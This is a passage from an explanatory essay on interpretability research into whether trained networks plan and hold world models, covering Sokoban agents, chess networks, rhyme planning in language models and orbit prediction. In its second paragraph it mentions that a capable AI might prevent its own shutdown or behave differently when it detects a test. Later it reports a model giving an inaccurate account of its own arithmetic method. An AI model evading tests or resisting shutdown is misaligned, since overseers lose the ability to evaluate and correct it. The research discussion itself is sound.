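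Suppose a wall-following robot and a planning robot each solve 10,000 randomly drawn mazes without loops. This is strong evidence about how they will perform on other mazes drawn in the same way, because a robot that failed in more than 3 of every 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. But the results give no information about mazes with loops, where a wall-follower that starts beside a free-standing block of wall goes round it for ever. Someone who knew the wall-follower's rule could predict this failure without testing the robot, whereas the results alone give no reason to expect the two robots to behave differently.

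Developers of AI systems can often widen their tests, as a maze designer can add loops, but not easily when the situation would be dangerous to create, such as one where a system really could prevent its developers from shutting it down. They can simulate the situation, but a capable system may notice the simulation and behave differently because of it. Harwood also suggests using knowledge of structure during training. If selecting for some harmless behaviour tends to produce a planner that would be dangerous elsewhere, developers could avoid selecting for it, even if the behaviour itself passed every test.

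## What has been found inside trained networks

A cleaning robot that turns left when its bag is full may contain a signal that represents the bag's present state. It may also contain a signal that represents a future outcome, the rubbish lying in the chute, and it may turn left because doing so leads to that outcome. The robot's success in many buildings doesn't establish any of these three things, so researchers have looked for them inside capable networks.

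Researchers mostly use probes to find out what information a network's activity carries, and interventions to find out whether that information affects what the network does.

### Routes inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that learned the game through 250 million steps of model-free reinforcement learning. The network has no built-in model of the game and no separate search program. Its design dates from 2019 and has three layers of memory laid out like the board, which the network runs through three times before each move.

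Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. They did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network must have computed most of the answer itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Holding the agent still for five steps gave the network 15 more rounds of computation and made the routes more accurate.

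To find out whether these routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They pushed the activity along the short route towards the pattern for "never used", and the activity at the start of the long route towards the pattern for setting off that way. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar size:

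| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The learned patterns worked better in every layer, most clearly for boxes in the third layer.

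The network therefore represents future events, and these representations control its moves. But it could still have memorized a route for each familiar layout, because such a network would also change course if somebody edited the memorized route. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network drops a blocked route or finds another when a wall appears, but they don't measure how often this happens.

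### How the routes grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by reading the parameters of a separately trained network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board. They found that 59 of these represent future paths. One, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

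The network builds a route in roughly four steps:

1. The picture of the board starts short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. A set of weights extends the segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

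The weights in step 2 contain part of a model of the game. A segment for "right" spreads to the square on the right, where a push to the right would put the box. The same weights apply everywhere on the board, so the network isn't looking up stored routes. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

This is good evidence that the agent chooses a route because of its outcome. A route survives because it connects a box to a target, and the agent then follows it. The finding also shows that model-free training by reward can produce a search over future events, so the optimistic view can't rest on the idea that such training produces only fixed responses.

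The search doesn't aim at reward, however. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels contain no measure of a route's length. The network usually picks short routes because they join up sooner. If a route grew by one square at each end in every round, a six-square route would be complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and note that its goal differs harmlessly from the training reward.

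This network's memory has the same shape as the board, which makes such a search unusually easy to learn. But Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more conventional network that played Sokoban, and in a version of this one that played a simple form of Pac-Man. Because the targets are visible in every level, the experiments show how the network reaches a target it can see, but not whether it would pursue one it had to remember.

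### Chess moves seen and then rejected

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but the network also plays well without search, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each has a winning line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They changed each position slightly so that a different move was best, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activity for one square into a run on the original. In one of the middle layers, copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct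 first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands. A probe could also identify the best third move 92% of the time.

So in these puzzles the network represents a future move, and that representation affects its present choice. But the puzzles were hard ones that the network had solved, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

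In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth move and weaker traces of the seventh. Cruz also tested positions with two good continuations. Disrupting the square of the third move in one continuation often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it compares the two. But the mechanism looks less like a general search than the Sokoban network's does. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another matters more when it doesn't. Their effects also depend on which moves land on the same square. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

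A network may represent a winning line without playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity in each layer of the same chess network into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. A probe still found signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, identifying the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

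The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these failures, this output rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers had learned a preference for safety, because safe moves are usually better in ordinary games. When they altered the network's activity to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

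The network is trained to match the move weights produced by a search program, and on these puzzles the search program would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The training objective therefore doesn't explain the errors. The network's preference for safety had carried over to positions where it was wrong. Finding that a network represents an outcome is thus not enough to predict what the network will do. A purely behavioural test would also have been misleading, since it would have suggested that the network couldn't find the winning line.

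### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, chooses a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke its internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead.

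The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time and usually changed the rest of the line to suit it. After a first line about moonlight, for example, injecting "green" changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The injections are much better evidence of a goal than the finished lines alone, because changing the planned word also changed the words before it. The model chose those earlier words because of a later word that it already represented.

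Three studies from 2026 disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activity between first lines with two different rhymes and added it to a single token at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in all the models. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to fill in that word. The models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must already have been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

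Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found only one model that used its activity at the line break to choose a rhyme. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from that activity in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced it with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of attempts. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the first line.

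Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if it represents a particular later word or idea and this representation causes both the later word and suitable words before it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this reliably. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features helped models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in cases where they had failed. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models rarely planned far ahead.

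Much of the disagreement is about where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by editing the last word of the first line, but editing the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, a result that agrees with Ma and Rui. After the last word is edited, a model may use that word when it produces the rhyme, without having selected a rhyme in advance. The changes to earlier words suggest some preparation, but it may begin late. In Gemma2 9B, the components that carry the rhyme forward have most of their effect near the end of the line. The evidence therefore supports planning a word or two ahead in many models and a whole line ahead in a few.

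A rhyme is also an outcome in the model's own text. None of these experiments gave a model a task that it had to complete despite obstacles, and current agents are far more capable than any of the models tested. Taufeeque and colleagues traced a goal from the board to the agent's moves, but none of these studies traced one as completely in a language-model agent.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

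Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always solve problems by a general method. The Transformer Circuits Thread study also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is about 92, and another works like a table of single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This account was wrong, so a model's explanation of why it acted is also weak evidence about its goals.

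Some networks trained on games also rely on many local rules. By 2023, researchers had found that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board, and that editing this representation changes its predictions. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) concluded that the network works out the state of the board from many small rules, each covering only certain patterns of moves and squares. These findings are evidence that the network represents a state that affects its output, but not that it represents a future outcome, since it only has to predict which moves are legal.

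In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate predictions show that a network has learned the law behind them. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet. A network that had organized its predictions around Newton's law of gravity should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces badly. The formulas that best fitted its answers were not Newton's and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

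Whether this network has a world model depends on the definition. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term for learned simulators, video generators and many other systems, and that even a policy can count as containing one. If a world model only has to predict what comes next, the orbit network has one for the kinds of orbit it trained on, but it lacks a compact law that it could apply to a new question. The theorems about capable agents require only that an agent accurately predict the results of each action, so they don't imply that it has found such a law.

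How a network computes its answers matters most when conditions change. A network that predicts orbits with many local rules may fail if somebody adds a much heavier planet, whereas one that uses Newton's law could still calculate the result. The Sokoban network could handle a board much larger than any in its training because its rule for extending a path is the same on every square.

### What an edit can prove

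Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model can be circular. Researchers typically change what they believe is the agent's representation of the world and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. According to Richens and colleagues, this assumes that the agent would act well after such changes. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that does well under enough changes must have a causal model, so the test can assume the world model it is meant to detect.

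Suppose researchers find a signal in a cleaning robot that is high whenever a door is locked. They raise it while the door is open, and the robot takes a detour. The signal might represent the locked door, or it might only be an instruction to turn north, since the robot would take the detour in either case. The detour is evidence of a model only if the researchers already assume that the robot chooses its route by working out where it can go.

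Interventions are still useful despite this warning. An edit can fail, as random edits to the Sokoban network usually did, so a successful one shows that the signal affects behaviour. It doesn't establish what the signal represents, but researchers can investigate that by looking for several effects that only one interpretation predicts. For example, the robot's signal might mean "the door is locked" or "turn north", and only the first meaning predicts both that raising the signal will change the robot's route when it approaches from the other side and that doing so will make no difference on trips that don't use the door.

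Probes have a similar weakness. Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe to find a model, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or partly in each. Bush and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by using very simple probes and comparing them with probes given only the board. Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues, compared their results with those from probes on networks with random parameters.

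Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis is less exposed to both problems because it doesn't depend only on how the agent responds to edits. Researchers can read from the weights that a path to the right continues on the next square to the right, and anybody can check this against the rules of the game. This was possible because the network is small and its memory matches the board. In a large language model, researchers don't know in advance which patterns of activity stand for which parts of the world, so they have to rely much more on probes and edits.
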